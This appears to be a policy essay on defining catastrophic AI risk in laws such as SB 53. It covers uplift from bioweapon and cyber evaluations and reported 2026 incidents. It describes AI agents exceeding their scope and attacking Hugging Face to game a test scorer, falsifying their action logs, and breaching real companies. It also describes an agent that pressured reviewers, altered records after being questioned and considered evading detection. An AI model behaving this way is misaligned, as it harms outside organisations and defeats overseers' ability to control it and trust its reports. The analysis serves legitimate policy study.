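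OpenAI's governance framework is the best evidence because it is both the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and its summary for the EU. Its cyber category has no oversight condition and expressly covers help to malicious actors, while California's list of crimes by unsupervised models appears under loss of control. OpenAI chose this approach even though it could have written a separate California document that followed the statute's narrower wording. It would have to change very little of the framework if California's legislature restored the words "assist in a cyberattack".

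A broad legal definition would still add work for developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The $1.2 billion attack on transformers would fall far below that but above the threshold in the US laws. OpenAI says its wider safeguards also address smaller harms, but a legal duty would make it formally assess more scenarios than its own policy does. A legal duty also brings lawyers, records and penalties, even when the tests are the same. A developer that has no safety policy, or has not signed the EU's Code, would have to create much of this from scratch. That is a real burden, but the public also has the least reason to trust these companies' precautions.

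### Policies that companies can rewrite

Even if developers already cover both routes, the history of Anthropic's policy is a good reason to doubt that the law can leave this to them. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" in its announcement of the February rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic may have had good reasons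 for each change, but a state that had relied on the original promise would have had no say in the changes.

OpenAI's policy also allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

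After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's safety policy required a pause in development. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It continued smaller-scale training and some work on Astra, a model it thought might have reached the Critical threshold. Whether this amounted to halting "further development" depends on how one reads the policy, which OpenAI both wrote and interprets.

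OpenAI was also rewriting its policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some of the changes made its practices stricter. It extended its monitoring to all training and testing with tools for its most capable models, which was estimated to use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to set out its new practices. Voluntary rules can change faster than statutes, which probably made the public safer in this case, but a company can loosen them just as quickly.

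SB 53's duty to follow a published framework partly closes this gap. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's power to enforce the parts of a framework that cover risks outside the statute's definition is also doubtful. OpenAI could delete its commitments on human-directed cyberattacks, explain why, and perhaps still comply with California law. The EU's Code would still require those commitments as long as OpenAI remained a signatory.

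## How much could a model help people cause a catastrophe?

A law that covers human-directed misuse makes sense only if models substantially help people cause harm. The evidence is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because a government institute has watched models carry out entire simulated attacks on request. The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. A large laboratory trial found that models helped beginners little, but developers' own tests suggest that they help trained people much more.

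### A trial with 153 beginners

Models do very well on written tests of virology, but anyone who wants to make a virus also needs hands-on laboratory practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with this practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

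The study randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. This comparison suits the legal question because California's exclusion for public information also depends on what a model adds to other sources.

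Together, the participants' tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, technical training or human help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

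Other results favored the group with models. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could lower the chance by about a quarter or more than double it.

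The participants' experience helps explain the weak result. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and told them to order the wrong materials, mistakes a beginner may not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavy users of the models were not clearly better at growing cells than light users.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't rule out that models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and far fewer people finished than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

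The result is weaker evidence about newer models. The 2026 models score higher on biology tests, but models were already beating experts on such tests in 2025, and the beginners still got little help from them. Higher scores are therefore weak evidence that models now help more with lab work. Fewer mistakes would be better evidence, because wrong sequences were one of the things that held people back.

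The trial provides even less evidence about trained attackers, whom it excluded. A working biologist can discard a model's wrong answers and use the rest. On the other hand, participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

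Even a small multiplier could matter for a law about catastrophic risk. Suppose 50 groups a year tried to cause mass casualties and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Multiplying each group's chance by 1.4 would raise the yearly probability of at least one success from about 5% to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and the true ones may be far lower. But models could also increase the number of groups that try. In the trial, people with models were more likely to start the tasks, which may matter as much as how many finished.

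### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic assesses help with known weapons separately from help with new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and is available only to vetted partners.

A model has what Anthropic calls CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. For CB-2, a higher bar, the model must be able to replace the few world-class specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

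Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability, though it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. It applies the label by default unless it finds compelling evidence to the contrary, so the label is a precaution and doesn't contradict the laboratory trial.

The company judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but found this much harder to decide than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such teams could probably use it to develop novel biological weapons faster and with a materially better chance of success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also classified that model as CB-1 but not CB-2.

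A model can therefore seriously help a weapons programme while falling below Anthropic's higher threshold. The help Anthropic describes could still count as expert-level assistance under California's SB 53, whether the weapon is known or new. The law's exclusion for public information would matter mainly for known weapons, because instructions for a new weapon would not yet be public.

The threshold also depends on the company. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that CB-2 previously concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. If the old wording set a lower threshold, Mythos 5 might have crossed it.

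#### How good is Anthropic's evidence?

The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a benign planning exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

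This result is suggestive, but six teams is a small sample. If all six had been equally good, the generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. The result fits Anthropic's main point, that the specialists' usual advantage had disappeared. But all the teams had the model, so the exercise could not show how large that advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic's tests of harmful scenarios had more mixed results. Five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. The group with the model did better, but a control group of three is too small for a precise estimate.

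Mythos 5 also had weaknesses that matter a great deal in a weapons programme. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, it presented invented figures as confidently as real ones, and it sometimes continued with plans after finding flaws in them. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. This may explain why beginners gained so little in the Cambridge laboratory, and it suggests that the danger is greatest when users already have much of the necessary skill.

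#### Few outsiders have checked

Anthropic brought in outsiders for Mythos 5, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte that probed the model for dangerous help. But Anthropic itself made the final judgment on the threshold, based partly on evidence it has not published.

The same problem arose with Mythos 5.1, which followed in September. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the published evidence, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. However, the review found no sign that any third party had assessed the chemical and biological risks before release, although Anthropic had given outsiders access to study other risks. It also noted that only three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

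No one has shown that the biological designs would work, either. Anthropic said it could not validate them in a laboratory before launch, so its evidence of uplift is largely experts' opinions of written plans. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good reason to discount such evidence somewhat, because forecasters had expected far more people to succeed in the laboratory than actually did.

Some evidence suggests that people seek this kind of help outside tests. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic described unnamed actors who had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. One had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described scientists who "used" the models to develop such weapons. WDBO's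 more cautious account is safer to rely on, because research that could lead to a weapon is still a long way from producing one.

### Simulated cyberattacks on request

Cyber capability is easier to measure because a model can carry out the attack itself, without relying on a person to learn laboratory skills. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about an earlier model in the Mythos family. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish.

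Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts in May, according to an AISI post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Part of the improvement may be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower more closely resembles the attack on a power grid, because the attacker must reach equipment that runs a physical process.

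#### Why these tests measure misuse

In AISI's test of whether Mythos Preview could take over a network by itself, AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and paid for the computing power. A criminal who had the model without its safeguards could do the same. The test therefore measures what a person could get the model to do by asking, not how likely it is to attack a network when nobody has asked.

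A skilled criminal might get more out of Mythos Preview than AISI did. The model failed in seven of its ten attempts in April, and a hacker watching it could have helped it past the steps where it got stuck. Yet SB 53's cyberattack item probably doesn't cover an attacker who helps the model this way, even though he is more likely to succeed than one who gives a single instruction and leaves.

#### How real networks differ

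The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff looking for intruders, they lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, an alarm at step 12 might end the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported in May that AISI was building harder tests with active defences.

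Many companies have weak defences, and criminals can choose which ones to attack. A success rate of three in ten is useful to a gang that can try a different company each day. But an attack on one small company is unlikely to cause $1 billion of damage. Although a thousand such attacks might cause that much in total, California's single-incident rule would probably exclude them.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

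A single attack is more likely to cause $1 billion in damage if it exploits a flaw in well-protected software that many organisations use. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are more directly relevant to this kind of attack than AISI's tests on simulated networks.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. A model can also get the rating by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

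OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

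These results are impressive, but they mostly concern finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had completed a whole attack on a defended organisation. AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview covered whole attacks, but on networks without defenders. Neither set of results shows a model completing every stage of an attack while competent people try to stop it.

OpenAI reached the rating through its own investigation. It was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, so outsiders should be able to check part of the investigation once the flaws are fixed and public. The published scores came from a version with fewer restrictions, intended for approved security work. Most customers get a more restricted version, so the scores measure what a criminal could do by getting around the restrictions or stealing the model, not what anyone can do with an ordinary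 account.

Because a criminal and a misaligned model would rely on the same skill, these results are also partly evidence about attacks that nobody requests.

### The gap between capability and harm

Sceptics reasonably ask where the damage is if models are so dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) reports one version of this argument, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

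A few months without a catastrophe after a powerful model's release is evidence against predictions that disaster would follow quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about rare events. If a model created a 10% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, about 95% of six-month periods would still pass without one. So we can't tell from a few quiet months whether the yearly risk is close to zero or 10%, which most legislators would consider intolerable.

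As of November 2026, no documented misuse of a model, including the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, was known to have reached California's harm threshold.

The case for covering misuse therefore rests on what models can do in tests. Those results are enough to raise the legal question, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concern foreseeable risk. But whether a particular model's risk is "material" also depends on how many people would try to cause a catastrophe, what else they would need and who might stop them.

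The case that a model could help people cause a catastrophe is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. An attacker with an unrestricted model already has most of what they need to attack a poorly defended network, and the main uncertainty is how well large targets can defend themselves. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable practical skill, and the best experiment so far found that 2025 models did little to provide that skill. A biological attack could kill many more people, though, so a small increase in its probability could justify the same legal duties. We most need better estimates of how much current models help trained biologists, because Anthropic reports the greatest help there and outsiders have checked it the least.

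## What counts as loss of control, and has it happened?

Several times in 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had authorised, and some of them broke into real companies. In each disclosed case, people could still shut the agents down once they noticed. Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. Some definitions cover any breach of instructions, while others apply only when nobody has a clear way to regain control. California's SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" but doesn't define the phrase, and it uses neither test.

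### How far the definitions differ

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, who compared definitions for Apollo Research, it covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", operates beyond the scope its operators intended, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. Taken literally, this would include OpenAI's agent Operator, which once made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

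Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that erased a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. This would arguably count as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice, because nobody could reliably direct the agent. It would not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter test of having no clear path to regaining control, because regaining it was simple.

RAND, a research organisation, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Under this definition, a company could lose control of an AI that has a working off switch if nobody was watching closely enough to use it.

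Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of failure, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation, which they do not count as loss of control, causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

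To set the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate their economic cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. The least costly came to about $30 billion, far above their $1.4 billion threshold between deviations and bounded loss of control. They concluded that researchers do not use the term "loss of control" for anything that had happened by 2025.

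The $1.4 billion threshold is debatable. It is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which also used a much lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent destroyed $1.2 billion worth of power transformers, the damage would exceed California's threshold but fall below Apollo's. Apollo's scheme would then put a regional blackout in the same category as an unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact.

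A bigger problem for lawmakers is that they used the same cost estimate to measure both severity and difficulty of containment. A model that copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did nothing would cost very little, so it would rank as a deviation even if nobody could ever regain control of it, while a model that did $2 billion of damage in four minutes and then stopped when ordered to would rank as bounded loss of control. A statute may need to assess how much harm a model does separately from whether anyone can stop it.

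### Scope, correction and recovery

Suppose a utility tells an agent to test the defences of one substation. The agent exceeds its authorised scope if it attacks forty. It resists correction if an engineer orders it to stop and it continues, hides its activity or disables the monitoring. It is beyond recovery if the utility, the developer and the authorities all try to stop it and fail. Lawmakers often put all three under one heading, although an agent can go far beyond its task and still stop as soon as someone tells it to.

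SB 53's wording best fits cases where an agent resists control. An agent that hides from its monitors or ignores an order to stop is evading control in the ordinary sense, even if it succeeds only briefly.

The wording is a looser fit for an agent that exceeds its scope, because the agent must have some control to evade. If the utility had named the one permitted substation, or had built a technical barrier around it, an agent that went further would probably count. If the engineer had typed only "test our defences", the agent could have attacked all forty substations while following its instructions. A developer could also argue that an agent that misread a map had made a mistake rather than evaded control.

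SB 53 can cover a loss of control even if the model is later recovered. An agent that escaped for ten minutes could count if a catastrophe was a foreseeable result. This is sensible, because ten minutes may be enough to wreck a power grid. A developer that publishes its model's weights can never recall the copies, but that alone would not count, because the model has not evaded anyone.

The AI Kill Switch Act mixes these failures with measures of harm. According to Ted Lieu's office, in *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), events that could trigger federal intervention include a model trying to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown, ten deaths, $100 million of economic damage, and "other loss-of-control scenarios". A model could cause $100 million of damage without resisting anyone, or evade shutdown without causing any damage.

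### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July tests, OpenAI had asked each agent only to break into a designated piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI had also meant the agents to work in isolation from one another.

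Many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, though the test's designers had not intended this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

The agents added nearly everything that followed. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised channel to communicate, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about the program that scored the tests, so they could pass off false solutions as real ones. OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to fool, so the attack did not improve their scores.

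No person had ordered or approved the attack, and in their written reasoning the agents often described it as outside their task. One agent held back for that reason, then went ahead after another agent posted a message reading "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

In its technical report, OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data. This was a serious breach, but the known damage is far below $1 billion.

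#### Did OpenAI lose control?

OpenAI could have stopped the tests, and its staff had seen warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity during an earlier run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July the company took a compromised internal system offline, then resumed the tests two days later. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

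OpenAI could shut the agents down, but it first had to realize that it needed to. Under RAND's definition, OpenAI probably lost control, because its oversight failed to constrain the agents and an attack followed. The breach easily meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. It also meets the EU Code's definition, read literally, because OpenAI plainly could not direct the agents reliably. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control once it understood what was happening.

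The breach would count as a deviation on Apollo's scale based on its cost. That label fits how much damage the breach did better than how well it was contained, because the agents' own developer did not notice the attack for days.

SB 53's wording on control fits the breach well. OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet", which is nearly a paraphrase of the statute. The cyberattack item also fits, because nobody was supervising the attack. The breach did not cause harm on the scale the definition describes, but the definition also covers a foreseeable risk of such harm from similar conduct.

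The evidence that the agents resisted correction is mixed. METR found that about 7% of the agents it studied had falsified parts of their own action records, in small tests of the technique. Where the agents gave a purpose in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same time on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. When Hugging Face cut off the others, the agents in METR's published examples mostly noted the loss of access, and some waited for it to return.

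Other activity looks more like resistance. From 13 to 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. METR's inquiry did not cover that period, so the main evidence is OpenAI's account. To read the enormous records it did examine, METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that the analysis probably contained errors. Its figures for how many agents took part are therefore more reliable than its explanation of why they took part.

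OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It did not say that one had already happened. That position is reasonable under the strictest definitions of loss of control, but it is harder to reconcile with the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

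People had asked these models to attack, but only in tests that were supposed to use isolated, fictional environments. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access available. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. For at least part of each incident, then, a model may have been following its instructions against a target it had reason to treat as fictional.

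The model's behavior once the target looked real matters more. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reported that the three models involved each behaved differently then. A model that stopped would have made an understandable mistake, but one that carried on would have gone beyond any sensible reading of its instructions. A law that treated all three incidents alike would obscure this difference.

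The incidents are hard to fit into SB 53's control item, because a model can't easily evade a barrier that somebody forgot to put up. The argument that an incident fits is stronger if the model kept going after the evidence changed. None of the three incidents meets the International AI Safety Report's definition, but all three probably meet the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, since the models operated beyond the scope that people had intended, whatever the reason.

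Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were affected, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. That rate, about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to ordinary use, where people set different tasks and developers apply more safeguards. The law firm also cautioned that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

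State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches, the earliest of which dated from April. This suggests the breaches caused little disruption. It also means a lack of complaints is weak evidence that agents are staying within their limits.

### The British tests

The UK's AISI also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set agents two cybersecurity challenges and deliberately given them access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

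AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It pressed human reviewers and their AI tools to run the code, and when someone questioned it, it altered earlier records and considered returning under another identity, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

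The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

It is not entirely clear what the agents were allowed to do. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI said it had not "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. But OpenAI said its model's two actions broke the internet rules in the test prompt. Both statements could be true if the prompt restricted some uses of the internet and did not mention others. AISI also acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. A human tester would know not to deceive a stranger even without a written rule against it, but a statute that refers to "control" may need to set a clearer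 limit than common decency does.

The agent that altered its records after someone questioned it came closer to resisting correction than anything Anthropic is known to have found. But SB 53's control item doesn't clearly cover this conduct, because it applies to a model that evades its developer or user, and the people the agent deceived were neither. The user was AISI, which detected the activity, ended the tests and disabled the agents' access. The item would apply more clearly if the altered records had also misled AISI.

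The table compares the conduct in each case with four definitions and leaves aside any threshold of harm.

| Incident | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU Code | SB 53's control wording | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Met | Met on a literal reading | Probably met | Not met |
| Anthropic models and three organisations, from April | Probably met | Arguable | Arguable; strongest if a model continued once the target looked real | Not met |
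| AISI's internet tests, July | Probably met | Arguable | Arguable; strongest if a model broke a stated rule | Not met |

### Should the law cover this route at all?

In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for extreme AI risks that focused only on misuse. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised it as one of the first legislative efforts on the subject but asked the senators to look beyond misuse. MIRI argued that increasingly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people used them. It warned of cyberattacks, manipulation of human operators and models copying themselves out of their developers' systems.

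In 2024 this was mostly a prediction. The events of 2026 bear out part of it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were running safety tests and none of them wanted to hurt anyone outside. MIRI also asked developers to test for these risks during training, without waiting for a model to be ready for release. The 2026 events support that recommendation too, because OpenAI traced the agents' unauthorised messages to training runs in May, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

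The incidents show that a law limited to misuse would leave out a kind of conduct that now occurs. If the Hugging Face agents had destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment, a misuse-only definition would not have applied, because no person intended the harm. The incidents do not confirm MIRI's prediction of catastrophe, since people contained every one of them and the known damage was modest.

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argued for focusing on misuse. Its two writers, who say they have no expertise in AI, argue that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". They see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, and they worry that talk of rogue AI distracts from the more obvious danger of people using these tools to do harm.

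The point about autonomy is correct and is a good reason to cover misuse, but it doesn't justify leaving out attacks that nobody directs, since a legal definition can cover both.

The essay's stronger point is that the high-profile incidents all happened in tests that pushed models to their limits. OpenAI's research supports this. It found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Using the July attack to estimate the danger to ordinary ChatGPT users would therefore greatly exaggerate it.

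But Hugging Face was not part of the test. The essay compares such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to its limits, but a regulator would still be concerned if the prototype crashed into someone's house. Not all the models were prototypes, either. METR estimated that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its normal safeguards. Developers also remove those safeguards during testing, so a law that covered only released products would miss the setting in which control has failed most visibly.

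The essay attributes the agents' behaviour to training that rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the models to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI similarly found that some kinds of complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. This explanation makes the incident less mysterious, but it also strengthens the case for regulating developers, because only they can correct the training.

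The writers also call "misalignment" incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. People do use the word loosely, but legislators can avoid the problem by not using it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading control, and a court could decide whether that happened by comparing what the model did with the limits its developer or user had set.

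Legislators have limited time, so the worry that loss of control will distract them from misuse has some force. The objection would be right if loss of control had pushed weapons and cybercrime out of the statutes, but so far the main US texts list it alongside misuse.

### Does the definition need any claim about volition?

Suppose one agent cuts a region's power to get a high test score, and another does so because a fault makes it repeat a command. The utility would lose the same transformers in both cases, and the developer could have prevented both by limiting what the agent could access. Neither fact depends on whether the score-seeking agent wanted anything, which philosophers could dispute.

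A definition of catastrophic risk does not need to distinguish misaligned systems from malfunctioning ones. Stix and colleagues count both misalignment and malfunction as possible causes of loss of control. They also recommend that developers limit a system's access and permissions to what its task requires, a precaution that works whatever caused the behaviour. The EU Code defines loss of control by what humans can no longer do, so its definition applies whether or not the system acted intentionally.

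California's wording is a little less safe because "evading" usually implies intent. A developer could argue that the faulty agent had not evaded anyone and that its failure was an ordinary accident. Legislators could prevent that argument by replacing "evading the control" with "operating outside the control". This would extend the law to malfunctions, but only those that created a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the statute's existing threshold.

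Deception is harder to define without some reference to purpose. For example, the Kill Switch Act has a trigger for a model that attempts to conceal its capabilities, but a low score on a dangerous-skills test may mean either that the model is hiding a skill or that it lacks it. Officials could check whether the model's performance changed when it had no reason to expect a test, or whether its written reasoning contained a plan to mislead, without deciding whether it has a will. Some of the Hugging Face agents wrote such plans openly. Courts already attribute intent to companies based on documents and conduct, without asking whether a company has a mind.

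Engineers have a better reason than legislators to ask why a model acted as it did, because the answer could help a developer change its training before the next incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. A statute could require such an investigation after any serious breach without deciding whether "motive" is the right word for what the investigators find.

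## Should a developer answer for harm that someone else chose to cause?

Suppose a criminal uses a model to carry out the $1.2 billion attack on the power grid, and the police catch him. People who would limit the definition of catastrophic risk to what models do on their own see little reason to involve the company that trained the model, because the choice to cause harm was his. They also argue that a model can't sort good requests from bad ones, that nobody can supervise a model once its weights are public, and that criminals had plenty of help before AI.

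A developer could answer for the attack by paying for the transformers. A weaker form of responsibility would require it to check before release how useful the model would be to such a man, and to take precautions. California's SB 53 mostly requires the checking. If the legislature added human-directed cyberattacks to the law's definition of catastrophic risk, that alone would not make any developer compensate a victim.

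### The criminal's choice

People naturally tend to blame only the criminal. First-year law students usually doubt at first that a merely careless person should ever pay for someone else's crime, according to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review.

Courts once came close to agreeing with the students, because they treated almost any crime by someone else as ending a careless person's liability. Lawyers call a crime that comes between the carelessness and the harm an intervening cause, and they call it a superseding cause if it relieves the careless person of liability. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2002) stated the modern rule that another person's crime generally ends the earlier person's liability, unless the crime was a foreseeable result of the earlier negligence.

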